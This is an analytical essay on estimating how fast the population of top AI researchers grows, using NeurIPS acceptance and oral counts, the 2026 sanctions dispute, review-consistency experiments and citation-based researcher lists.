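NeurIPS counted 15,920 people who submitted papers in 2019. It didn't publish how many had one accepted, but about 5,000 is a reasonable estimate. If the 6,743 submissions averaged four authors each, there were about 27,000 authorships, or 1.7 per person. If most people submitted one paper, fewer submitted two, and the number kept falling by the same factor with each further paper, then a 21.6% chance of acceptance per paper would give 32% of them, or about 5,100 people, at least one accepted paper. With three authors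 per paper the figure would be about 4,100, and with five it would be about 5,900. If some people had better odds than others, all three estimates would be lower, because more of the acceptances would go to the same people. Probably between a quarter and a third of those who submitted therefore had a main-track paper accepted.

They could still be roughly the top 20% of all AI researchers, because people who submit to NeurIPS are probably stronger on average than people who never do. Checking this would require an estimate of the total number of AI researchers, which the acceptance rate doesn't provide.

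### Bigger teams and busier authors

The average number of authors on an accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to Rangarajan and Krishnan. That is growth of 3% a year. If teams have kept growing at that rate since 2019 and the number of papers per person has stayed the same, the number of NeurIPS authors has grown by about 28% a year, compared with 24% for papers. Rangarajan and Krishnan attribute the rise in team size partly to real collaboration between institutions and partly to looser norms about who counts as an author. Only the collaboration would mean that more people are doing the research.

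Larger teams can raise the number of successful authors even when nobody joins the field. Suppose 1,000 researchers work in pairs and each pair submits one paper. The conference accepts a quarter of the 500 papers, or 125, so 250 researchers succeed. Now suppose they submit 500 papers in teams of four, with each person on two papers. The conference again accepts 125, but everyone has two chances, so about 438 people succeed. The number also rises if they keep working in pairs but write twice as many papers.

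| | Papers accepted | People with an accepted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of two, one paper per person | 125 | 250 |
| Teams of four, two papers per person | 125 | 438 |
| Teams of two, two papers per person | 250 | 438 |

In both changed cases, the number of successful people rises by 75%, although the field has the same 1,000 researchers throughout. The paper count doesn't rise when teams grow, but it does rise when people write more papers.

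There is less evidence on papers per person. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists robotics researcher Sergey Levine with the most accepted papers, at 12, followed by Francis Bach with 10 and Pieter Abbeel, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Yoshua Bengio with 9 each. The numbers drop quickly after that. Sorbonne University put Matthieu Cord among the 50 most prolific authors with only four papers. Counting authorships would give Levine as much weight as 12 people with one paper each, but there are too few people with that many papers to dominate the total.

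The submission figures also show that a few very prolific authors did little to inflate the count in 2019. Only 85 of the 15,920 people who submitted papers that year submitted ten or more, and their acceptance rate was 24.7%, barely above the average. The programme chairs simulated a limit on submissions per author and found that a limit of 15 would have removed 1.5% of that year's papers, and a limit of ten would have removed 4.3%. Growth in the number of people who submit two or three papers instead of one would affect the count more.

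That kind of growth seems likely now that language models can help with writing. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) mentions an analysis that found invented citations in many of the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, a sign that authors had used AI to produce the references. If accepted papers per person rose by 2% a year, the 28% growth in authors would fall to about 26%. ICLR would be the best place to measure this, because the author lists of its rejected papers are public. An analyst could divide each year's authorships on all submissions by the number of different people. If the ratio is rising, some of the growth in successful authors comes from people having more chances to get a paper accepted.

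### The 2026 sanctions dispute

Everything so far assumes that the same kinds of people submit to a conference every year. In March 2026, NeurIPS nearly excluded some of them by accident.

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in San Diego and must comply with US sanctions. On March 23 it released a handbook for the 2026 main track that barred submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to a US Treasury search tool. As The Transmitter explained, the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. The Wire China reported that the tool's database includes dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the rule in effect also shut out Huawei and SenseTime. People who work with them seemed to be excluded too. Chinese institutions had overtaken American ones in the number of papers at NeurIPS the year before, according to an analysis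 that The Wire China cites.

Some researchers in China and elsewhere called for a boycott. On March 26 Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, announced that she wouldn't review for the conference. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee reviewing. Chinese professional bodies, including the China Computer Federation, withdrew travel funding and also called for a boycott.

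The most concrete penalty came from the China Association for Science and Technology, a large national body that funds research projects and travel. In its *Statement* (2026), dated March 27, the association stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for the association's own projects. The association said it would still recognise the influence of such papers if China's national scientific societies evaluated them fairly.

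NeurIPS apologised the same day, blaming a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It replaced the link with one to a narrower list of sanctioned people and companies. It said that the policy was the same as in earlier years and that it had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. The ban had lasted four days, and the deadline for papers was still more than five weeks away.

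The association kept its decision anyway. In April a researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that it was hard to decide whether to submit, partly because co-authors elsewhere had different constraints. Another Chinese scientist, a former area chair, said that many colleagues had decided against submitting because a NeurIPS paper might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Both were quoted anonymously, and neither gave a number.

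No figures on the effect on submissions seem to be public. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals for workshops, the smaller themed meetings that follow the main programme, and called this a significant increase. That rules out a general collapse of interest, but the proposals come from a few organisers and are weak evidence about thousands of paper authors. The break was far from complete, since one of the invited speakers in Sydney is Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Liu is the first person to give an invited talk at the main venue while working at a university or research institute in mainland China.

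A similar case suggests the effect may have been modest. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI, another large AI conference, in its ranking of venues. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that this didn't reduce submissions from Chinese researchers, who sent more papers to the 2026 meeting than anyone else, though visa problems kept many from attending. But a lower ranking is a milder penalty than a call for a boycott, so Chinese researchers may have reacted more strongly to the NeurIPS dispute.

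Even a partial boycott could badly distort a series. If NeurIPS had kept growing at 24%, it would have accepted about 6,600 papers in 2026. If a tenth of those were missing, measured growth would be 12%, half the true rate. If their authors came back in 2027, measured growth would jump to 38%, even though the number of researchers had not changed unusually in either year.

In 2026, the year of the dispute, NeurIPS is also meeting on three continents for the first time, in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, which may have drawn in people who couldn't have travelled to a single site. A boycott and easier travel would push submissions in opposite directions, so the 2026 total won't be enough to tell how large either effect was. An analyst could learn more from the author lists, by checking how many people at Chinese institutions who published at NeurIPS in 2024 or 2025 are missing in 2026, and how many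 of those appear at the next ICLR or ICML. Authors who have only changed venue would still appear in a count of everyone with a paper at any of the three conferences.

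## Using oral presentations as a stricter test

A single NeurIPS now has thousands of main-track authors, so analysts who want a smaller elite often count only those whose papers were chosen for oral presentation. MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019) did this for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted 1,011 papers and chose 30 of them as orals. Those 30 papers had 113 authors. MacroPolo's follow-up article, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), called these 113 the top 1% of the field and the other 3,824 accepted authors the top 20%. The two labels are slightly inconsistent. If all accepted authors make up the top 20%, the oral authors, who were 2.9% of them, are about the top 0.6%.

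### Who gets a talk

At NeurIPS 2021, area chairs could recommend a paper for an oral or a spotlight, and the senior area chairs and programme chairs made the choice together. That year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, write in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the considerations included reviewers' scores and interest to a broad audience.

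Review scores for orals and posters overlap. At NeurIPS 2025, orals averaged 4.83 on a six-point scale, spotlights 4.66 and posters 4.25, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*. The lowest-scoring oral had 4.0, below the average poster, and the highest-scoring poster had 5.3. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) shows a similar gradient at ICLR, with average ratings of 7.74 for orals and 7.24 for spotlights on a ten-point scale.

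The number of orals depends on the time available. NeurIPS 2025 scheduled 20-minute talks in five rooms at once, or 15 talks an hour, so the 87 orals on its fact sheet needed nearly six hours. A conference can show more posters by renting a bigger hall, but to add talks it needs more hours or more parallel rooms, and more rooms mean a smaller audience for each talk. The organisers also seem to group talks by theme. In the first hour, all three talks in one ballroom were about the mathematics of online learning, in which an algorithm makes decisions one after another. A strong paper may be harder to place if no other talks share its theme.

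The schedule also supports the explanation that the fact sheet's 87 orals cover several tracks, while the main track had 77. It includes *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper on how similar language models' outputs are, which won a best paper award for the datasets and benchmarks track. That track has its own chairs and received 1,995 submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS introduced the datasets track in 2021, so 77 is the right figure to compare with the 30 orals of 2018.

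### How fast the number of orals has grown

The counts below are Paper Copilot's, except for the 2025 spotlights, which come from root's forum post. There is no breakdown for 2022.

| Year | Orals | Spotlights | Orals as a share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15 | 67 | 3.7% |
| 2016 | 45 | none | 7.9% |
| 2017 | 41 | 112 | 5.9% |
| 2018 | 30 | 167 | 3.0% |
| 2019 | 36 | 164 | 2.5% |
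| 2020 | 106 | 280 | 5.6% |
| 2021 | 55 | 260 | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 67 | 378 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 61 | 326 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 77 | 688 | 1.5% |

Between 2018 and 2025, orals grew by 14% a year and accepted papers by 27%. The organisers decide how many talks to schedule, so the number of orals is much like a fixed-number cut-off that they occasionally raise. It would have grown at the same rate however many excellent papers people had written, so these figures don't show that the elite grew half as fast as the rest of the field.

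The result also depends heavily on the first year chosen.

| Period | Growth of orals a year | Growth of accepted papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2025 | 18% | 29% |
| 2016–2025 | 6% | 28% |
| 2017–2025 | 8% | 29% |
| 2018–2025 | 14% | 27% |
| 2019–2025 | 14% | 24% |
| 2020–2025 | −6% | 23% |
| 2021–2025 | 9% | 23% |

The 106 orals in 2020 are the main outlier. The lack of room limits at an online conference doesn't explain the count by itself, because NeurIPS also met online in 2021 and chose only 55. A trend line fitted to all seven known counts from 2018 to 2025, rather than just the two end years, gives growth of about 10% a year. The counts are so scattered that the 95% confidence interval runs from a 6% annual decline to 28% annual growth, a range that includes the growth rate of accepted papers.

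Adding spotlights makes the numbers larger but no more reliable. Orals and spotlights together grew by an average of 12% a year from 2018 to 2024. Then the number of spotlights more than doubled in a single year, which raised the average annual growth since 2018 to 21%.

Counting people instead of papers would also give a different growth rate. Orals averaged 3.8 authors in 2018, and the first 14 talks on the 2025 schedule averaged 6.9. If those 14 are typical, the 77 orals in 2025 had about 530 authors, and the number of people with an oral grew by about 25% a year. The sample is small and includes one paper with 18 authors, but the estimate is still 21% without the two longest author lists. An analyst should therefore collect the full author lists before quoting 14% as the growth in top researchers. Larger teams also raise the number of accepted authors, so the higher rate doesn't show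 that the elite kept pace with the field.

ICML's practice has changed even more since 2022, when every accepted paper got a talk. It had 144 orals in 2024. Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* lists 108 for 2025, and papers.cool lists 168 for 2026. If only the 118 long talks of 2022 count as orals, the number grew by 9% a year to 2026, while accepted papers grew by about 52% a year. If every talk counts, the number fell by 86% over the whole period. The labels can also overlap. Paper Copilot's 2,947 posters and 313 spotlights for 2025 add up to its total of 3,260 accepted papers, so the 108 orals must be among them, and adding all three groups counts some papers twice.

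(The lower total of 6,352 accepted papers that some sources give for ICML 2026 is probably not a misprint. *International Conference on Machine Learning*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, pairs it with 23,918 submissions. That gives the same acceptance rate as the fact sheet's figures, so the lower total probably comes from a different stage of the count.)

### Two committees, the same papers

For orals to serve as a test of quality, different referees should pick roughly the same papers. NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by having two committees judge the same papers.

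Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs in 2014, ran the first experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how they chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two committees, and had each committee review those papers independently. The process was completed for 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

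The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers. They copied 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew a second copy existed. Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed the 882 copied papers that were still under review when authors first saw their reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
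| Papers with differing decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Differing decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee didn't accept | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a level, and if disagreements within that margin count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. However, the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after reading their reviews, and counting these as agreement makes reviewing look more consistent than it was. Without them, the committees differed on 26.6% of papers.

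The committees agreed much less on which papers to highlight. One recommended 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The next table shows, for each recommendation in 2021, what the other committee did with the same paper, so every paper that both committees accepted appears twice.

| One committee recommended | Number | Other committee: oral or spotlight | Other committee: poster | Other committee: reject |
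|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Spotlight | 48 | 6 | 16 | 26 (54%) |
| Poster | 347 | 22 | 148 | 177 (51%) |

One committee's spotlights were as likely as its ordinary posters to be rejected by the other committee. But the other committee accepted all six papers recommended as orals, which would happen only once in 64 tries if each had an even chance. This suggests that a second committee is unusually likely to accept an oral, although six papers are too few to rely on, and neither committee recommended any of the other's orals for an oral or even a spotlight.

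Competent committees can disagree about which papers deserve talks. If a tenth of all papers would make good talks and there is room for one in a hundred, two such committees will rarely choose the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could also agree perfectly and still choose badly, if they accepted the papers with the most references. Testing whether committees choose well requires some later measure of a paper's worth.

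### Whether reviewers can predict influence

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 papers presented there. They compared the logarithm of each paper's citations with its average review score, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers. To make the adjustment, they split the score that reviewer *j* gave to paper *i* into three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

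Here *f*ᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's general leniency, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Across all the reviews, shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion a variance of 1.27. About half of the variation in scores that remains after removing leniency therefore depends on who reviewed the paper.

The correlation between adjusted scores and citations was 0.05 for accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. For these 680, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

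The figure is near zero partly because accepted papers mostly have high scores, and scores that vary so little can't explain much of the variation in citations. But two other questions on the same review form predicted citations better. Citations had a correlation of 0.16 with reviewers' yes-or-no guess about whether a paper might have a major impact, and 0.25 with reviewers' confidence in their own review. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use.

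The relationship is also weak at later conferences. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compares the scores of accepted papers with the logarithm of their citations per month. The correlation was between 0.09 and 0.10 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and between 0.12 and 0.19 for ICLR from 2018 to 2023. Even at 0.19, scores account for less than 4% of the variation in citations.

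Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied a different kind of influence, called disruptiveness, using 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The measure uses the citation network to estimate how far the work that follows a paper departs from the work the paper built on. Review scores had essentially no correlation with disruptiveness (0.005 at most), and accepted and rejected papers were equally disruptive on average. This is limited evidence against reviewers, because Huang could calculate the measure for only 62% of the papers and used only citations between ICLR papers. Many of the missing papers had been rejected and never posted online. Disruptiveness also differs from importance. For example, a paper that won an ICLR award for a new way of generating images ranks in the bottom third, even though many people built on it.

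Chairs consider more than scores when choosing orals, so orals could still be more influential than their scores suggest. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) supports this with an early comparison from CVPR, the computer vision conference, where the median 2008 oral had more than twice as many citations as the median poster. Both groups included papers with many citations and papers with few.

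Orals have not consistently been the most cited papers at recent machine learning conferences. According to *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, the three most cited submissions to ICLR 2024 were a withdrawn paper with 3,106 citations, a poster with 2,918 and a spotlight with 2,203. A year later, two of the top three were orals. Citations also depend on topic. *The Publication Choice Problem* (2025) notes that NeurIPS tends to highlight theory and methods, which attract fewer citations than applied work. An excellent oral on the mathematics of online learning can therefore get fewer citations than an average poster on language models.

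Even a clear citation advantage for oral presentations wouldn't prove that chairs pick the best work, because a talk to a large audience also publicizes the paper. Authors' rankings of their own papers avoid this problem because readers don't see them. Before ICML 2023 announced its decisions, authors who had submitted several papers could rank them. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), the accepted papers that authors had ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations after 16 months, about twice as many as those they had ranked lowest. The ratio was nearly the same among rejected papers. So authors could see some differences in promise that the accept-or-reject decision did not capture.

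### When errors distort growth

Random mistakes matter less for a growth rate than for a list of names. If each year's selection misses the same share of strong researchers and includes the same share of others, the count may be wrong by a constant factor, but its growth rate will still be right. This holds only if the mix of strong and ordinary work also stays the same.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 strong papers and 9,000 ordinary ones. It accepts 80% of the strong papers and, by mistake, 10% of the ordinary ones, for a total of 1,700.

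| Change from the first year | Strong papers | Ordinary papers | Accepted | Growth in accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,700 | |
| Both kinds double | 2,000 | 18,000 | 3,400 | 100% |
| Both kinds double, and 12% of ordinary papers get in | 2,000 | 18,000 | 3,760 | 121% |
| Only ordinary papers double | 1,000 | 18,000 | 2,600 | 53% |

In the second row, the errors don't distort the measured growth. In the third, reviewing gets slightly worse as the conference grows, and the count overstates the growth of strong work. The last row has the original error rates and no growth in strong papers, yet the count rises by half. An analyst looking for a difference between the growth of the elite and that of the field can't assume that steady errors cancel out, because they make the two growth rates look more similar.

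The size of the programme determines the number of orals, so selection errors change only which papers are chosen. If half of the 30 orals in 2018 were among the best papers, but only 40% of the 77 in 2025 were, the number of well-chosen orals rose from 15 to about 31, or 11% a year, compared with 14% for all orals.

NeurIPS reviewing shows no sign of having become noisier between 2014 and 2021, although submissions rose more than fivefold. The rate of differing decisions fell by 2.9 percentage points. Given the sample sizes, the true change could be anything from a fall of ten points to a rise of four, so a large increase in noise is unlikely. But submissions have more than doubled again since 2021, and the 2025 chairs thought this growth was making reviews noisier. There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment since then.

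The selection of orals could have become more arbitrary even if the reviewing stayed as good as before. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that committees' choices were closer to chance when selection was stricter. The committees disagreed 35% less often than they would have by chance about which papers to accept, but only 8% less often about which to make orals or spotlights. NeurIPS chose 0.6% of submissions as orals in 2018 and 0.4% in 2025, so the test became stricter as the conference grew. This kind of change makes errors increase with the size of the conference.

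### Pooling years and requiring repeated success

One remedy is to count everyone who had an oral in any of the last few years, which smooths out some of the variation caused by scheduling. There were 107 orals in 2017–2019 and 205 in 2023–2025, so growth was 11% a year between the middle years of the two periods. Growth is 8% if the first period is 2016–2018, but only 4% if it is 2018–2020, because the 106 orals of 2020 make up most of that total. Pooling narrows the range of answers, but it doesn't remove the unusual year and keeps it in the series for longer.

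Pooling years also helps because a good researcher whom the chairs pass over one year may get a talk the next. The alternative, requiring more than one oral, excludes people who were lucky once. To compare the two approaches, suppose a field has 200 strong researchers, each with a 10% chance of an oral every year, and 9,800 others, each with a 0.2% chance.

| Test | Strong researchers counted | Others counted | Share of those counted who are strong |
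|---|---|---|---|
| An oral this year | 20 | 20 | 51% |
| At least one oral in five years | 82 | 98 | 46% |
| Orals in at least two of five years | 16 | 0.4 | 98% |

Pooling five years finds four times as many of the strong researchers, with little loss of accuracy. Requiring a second oral removes nearly all the mistakes but misses 92% of the strong researchers. Real results would be less clear-cut, because the example treats each year's success as independent. A beginner in a successful group can share in several orals, just as they can share in several acceptances.

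For measuring growth, repeated success has a less obvious flaw. Let *S* be the number of orals a year and *N* the number of researchers. If teams stay the same size, each person's chance of an oral is proportional to *S*/*N*. When that chance is small, the chance of two orals within the window is proportional to its square, so the number of people who achieve it is proportional to

*N* × (*S*/*N*)² = *S*²/*N*

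If *S* grows by 14% a year and *N* by 27%, this number grows by only about 2% a year. Even if the researchers were as good as ever and the reviewing as accurate, the count would grow far more slowly than the field because talks had become scarcer relative to the field.

Newcomers make the problem worse. In a field that grows by 25% a year and loses nobody, only 41% of researchers have been active for all of a five-year window, and the rest have had fewer chances to earn two orals. When growth speeds up, that share falls and the count lags further behind. Requiring two orals is therefore useful for listing strong researchers at one date, but it is a poor way to measure how fast their number is growing. A pooled count that requires only one oral is safer for measuring growth, provided the analyst also reports how many talks the conference offered each year. That number may change again in 2026,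 when NeurIPS meets at three sites.

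## Counting highly cited researchers

The number of researchers who pass a citation threshold can rise or fall with the number of citations a field produces, which nobody sets. Conference organisers, by contrast, decide how many talks to schedule. To count highly cited researchers, an analyst has to pick a database, decide which papers are about AI, set a citation window, adjust for differences between fields and years, share the credit among authors and choose a threshold.

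### From citations to a count of people

Citation counts vary widely between databases. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 AI conference papers using OpenAlex, a free database. OpenAlex listed 5,611 citations for *Faster R-CNN*, about a tenth of the 56,700 reported when the paper won its NeurIPS award. Li and colleagues warn that OpenAlex can undercount citations to famous papers because it counts different versions separately. Their data also date *Faster R-CNN* to 2016 instead of 2015, which would put it in the wrong year's ranking.

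Coverage also differs between studies. Li and colleagues searched for papers by DOI, a permanent identifier that many machine learning papers seem to lack, and found 23,135 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2000 and mid-2024. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) matched titles instead, mostly in the database Semantic Scholar, and found 26,392 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR alone between 2014 and 2024. If a database's coverage improves from year to year, the count grows even if the field doesn't. For a similar reason, the definition of an AI paper, whether by venue, keyword or subject code, has to stay the same.

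Even if the citation window is the same length for every paper, it favours conferences that meet early in the year when it runs in calendar years. ICLR usually meets in spring and NeurIPS in December, so an ICLR paper has about seven more months to collect citations before the year ends. Citations also seem to arrive sooner than they used to. Li and colleagues found that, among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to get there fell from about 1,150 days in the early 2000s to about 700 in the early 2020s. A two-year window would therefore catch more of a paper's citations now, even if its lifetime total were no higher. But part of the fall is an artefact, because a paper from 2022 can only be in the sample if it reached 25 citations quickly.

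Computer vision papers took about 800 days on average, less time than papers in other subfields. Without an adjustment for subfield, a count of highly cited researchers would partly measure the growth of computer vision. The usual adjustment compares each paper only with others from the same subfield and year.

### Four published lists

Several organisations have already made these choices and publish lists of names.

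| List | Latest size | What sets the size | How it covers AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarivate Highly Cited Researchers | 6,802 people | Square root of the number of authors in each field | Within computer science, journal papers only |
| Stanford-Elsevier top 2% | Over 100,000 people | Top 100,000 in all of science, plus the top 2% of each subfield | One subfield of 174, shared with image processing |
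| AI 2000 | 2,000 places | 100 people in each of 20 areas | 48 conferences and journals |
| Dongbi top 100 | 100 people | A fixed number | 96,961 papers from 2015 to 2024 |

Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science database, starts with papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. In each field, it counts the people who wrote such papers over 11 years and takes the square root of that number (Clarivate, 2023). With 10,000 authors, the square root is 100, so the threshold would be the number of top papers written by the author who ranks 100th on that count. In one of Clarivate's invented examples, the threshold is 11 papers and 1,112 citations. A researcher with 10 papers can still qualify, but needs 2,920 citations.

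People whose top papers fall in several fields can qualify by adding up fractions of each field's threshold. For example, seven papers in a field with a threshold of eight count as 7/8. They qualify if their fractions total at least 1 for both papers and citations. These "cross-field" researchers received 3,251 of the 7,090 awards in Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026), and 118 awards were in computer science.

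If the number of authors in a field grew by 25% a year, the square-root rule would increase the field's places by 11.8% a year, the same rate as under Price's rule. The whole list has grown much more slowly, from 6,602 people in Clarivate's *Executive Summary Highly Cited Researchers 2021* (2021) to 6,802 in 2026, or 0.6% a year. That figure means little because the rules keep changing. Clarivate (2025) restored mathematics after leaving it out for two years. According to its FAQ page, *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), the company adjusts its thresholds every year and keeps them secret to discourage gaming. When it moved towards more automated screening, the number of awards fell in 12 of 21 categories, although Clarivate reported a modest rise overall.

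The bigger problem for AI is that Clarivate counts only articles and reviews in journals. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 NeurIPS conference paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, therefore doesn't count toward its authors' selection for the list.

Clarivate's list is more useful for comparing countries, though rule changes affect those comparisons too. Mainland China's awards rose twelve-fold between 2015 and 2025, according to infoDOCKET's *New analysis from Clarivate Highly Cited Researchers key trends 2015 2025* (2026), and China now leads in computer science. Part of the rise must come from the cross-field category, which Clarivate added in 2018 and which now accounts for 46% of all awards.

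The Stanford-Elsevier list does include conference papers. John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues produce it from Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. They rank scientists by a "c-score" that combines six citation measures, three of which count only papers with the scientist as sole, first or last author. The number of papers a scientist publishes doesn't affect the score, according to the list's *Frequently Asked Questions*. According to PolyU's *World’s Top 2% Most-Cited Scientists by Stanford University (single-year)*, the 2025 edition includes anyone in the overall top 100,000 or the top 2% of a subfield. One version covers whole careers and another covers only citations received in 2024.

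The 2% rule selects a fixed share of each subfield, so the number of AI researchers it includes grows only as fast as the subfield. The number in the overall top 100,000 can grow faster, but that ranking compares AI researchers with those in fields such as medicine and physics, and their number would rise if AI papers started citing more work. The list also assigns scientists to the subfield with the largest share of their papers, so a physicist who moved into AI three years ago may still count as a physicist.

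An analyst could try to build a time series from the single-year lists. *Stanford rankings* (emiliojuarez.es, 2026) gives dates for eight versions from July 2019 to September 2025, although two came out within four weeks of each other in 2022. Each version uses Scopus's author profiles as they stood at the time, so when Scopus merges two profiles of the same person, the result can look like a change in the field.

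AI 2000, a list from the researcher database AMiner, always has 2,000 places, so its growth rate is zero by design. For the 2020 list, AMiner considered 291,634 authors of 140,377 papers at 44 venues. For 2026 it considered 457,356 authors of 291,877 papers at 48 venues, according to HKU's *Prof.Reynold Named 2026 AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Honorable Mention in Database* (2026). The chance of getting a place fell from about 0.7% to 0.4%. The pool of candidates isn't a reliable headcount, since the venues changed and the number of different authors per paper fell from 2.1 to 1.6 while teams were growing. Either people were writing many more papers each or AMiner had changed how it matches names. The list also gives every area 100 places whatever its size, so it is easier to get in from a small area than from a large one.

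The data company Dongbi and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization published the Dongbi list in a 2025 report. TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) describes the scoring system as proprietary, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the list for earlier years. The paper counts behind the list also look odd, because they fell by 13% in 2024, from 17,074 to 14,786, while accepted papers rose by 25% at NeurIPS and by more than 40% at ICML and ICLR. A delay in adding recent papers to the database seems a more likely explanation than TMTPOST's, which is that research turned to "targeted innovation".

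None of the four lists gives a usable growth rate for the number of top AI researchers. To calculate one, an analyst has to go back to the papers and apply the same threshold to every year.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose citations per researcher follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, and the typical level of citations is *s*. The number of researchers with more than *T* citations is then proportional to

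*N* × (*s*/*T*)^α

If the number of researchers *N* grows by 25% a year, citations per researcher rise by 10% and α is 1.5, the number above the threshold grows by 44% a year (1.25 × 1.1^1.5 = 1.44), even if the quality of researchers doesn't change. If α is 2, the number grows by 51% a year, because a higher α means a thinner tail, which leaves more people just below the threshold.

The next table starts with 10,000 researchers, of whom 100 have more than 1,000 citations, and compares three ways of setting the threshold.

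| Year | Researchers | Above 1,000 citations | In the top 1% | Above a fixed share of all citations in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 30,518 | 624 | 305 | 57 |
| 10 | 93,132 | 3,890 | 931 | 33 |
| **Growth a year** | 25% | 44% | 25% | −11% |

An adjustment can also overcorrect, as the last column shows. If a researcher needs a fixed percentage of the field's citations to qualify, such as 0.01%, fewer people qualify each year because the total is divided among more researchers.

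Citations per paper rise only if growth in the number of papers speeds up, reference lists get longer or other fields start citing AI more. If the number of papers grows steadily by 25% a year and each cites 40 papers from two years before, every paper always receives 40 × 1.25² = 62.5 citations. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that reference lists did get longer, from an average of about 11 works per NeurIPS paper in 1987 to 61 in 2022, a rise of 5% a year. By 2024 the average had dropped to 55, so this effect may have stopped or reversed.

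Ranking each year's papers or researchers only against each other removes the drift. If everyone's citations rise by 10%, the order stays the same and so does the top 1%. But this turns the threshold into a fixed share, and the elite grows at 25% because the field does. (If the analyst ranks papers and then counts their authors, the number of people also rises with team size.)

Ranking also removes any real improvement. If researchers' work became 10% more useful every year, and citations rose by 10% as a result, the unadjusted count should grow faster than the field. Citations alone can't show how much of a rise is inflation and how much is better work, so the analyst has to assume a split before calculating the growth rate.

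### Citations at AI conferences

Ma and colleagues collected the citations of 60,406 full-length papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. The table shows ICLR and three conferences on language processing. The last column is calculated from the two before it, using the fact that in a Pareto distribution the share of papers above 100 citations is 10^α times the share above 1,000.

| Conference | Average citations | Median | Over 100 citations | At least 1,000 | Implied α |
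|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 230 | 35 | 26.9% | 2.94% | 1.0 |
| ACL | 98 | 32 | 20.8% | 1.09% | 1.3 |
| NAACL | 163 | 26 | 15.8% | 0.75% | 1.3 |
| EMNLP | 81 | 20 | 13.7% | 0.73% | 1.3 |

These exponents are rough because the data mix ten-year-old papers with papers barely a year old, and because citations per researcher may be distributed differently from citations per paper. With α between 1.0 and 1.3, the count in the example would grow by 38% to 41% a year, a little less than 44%.

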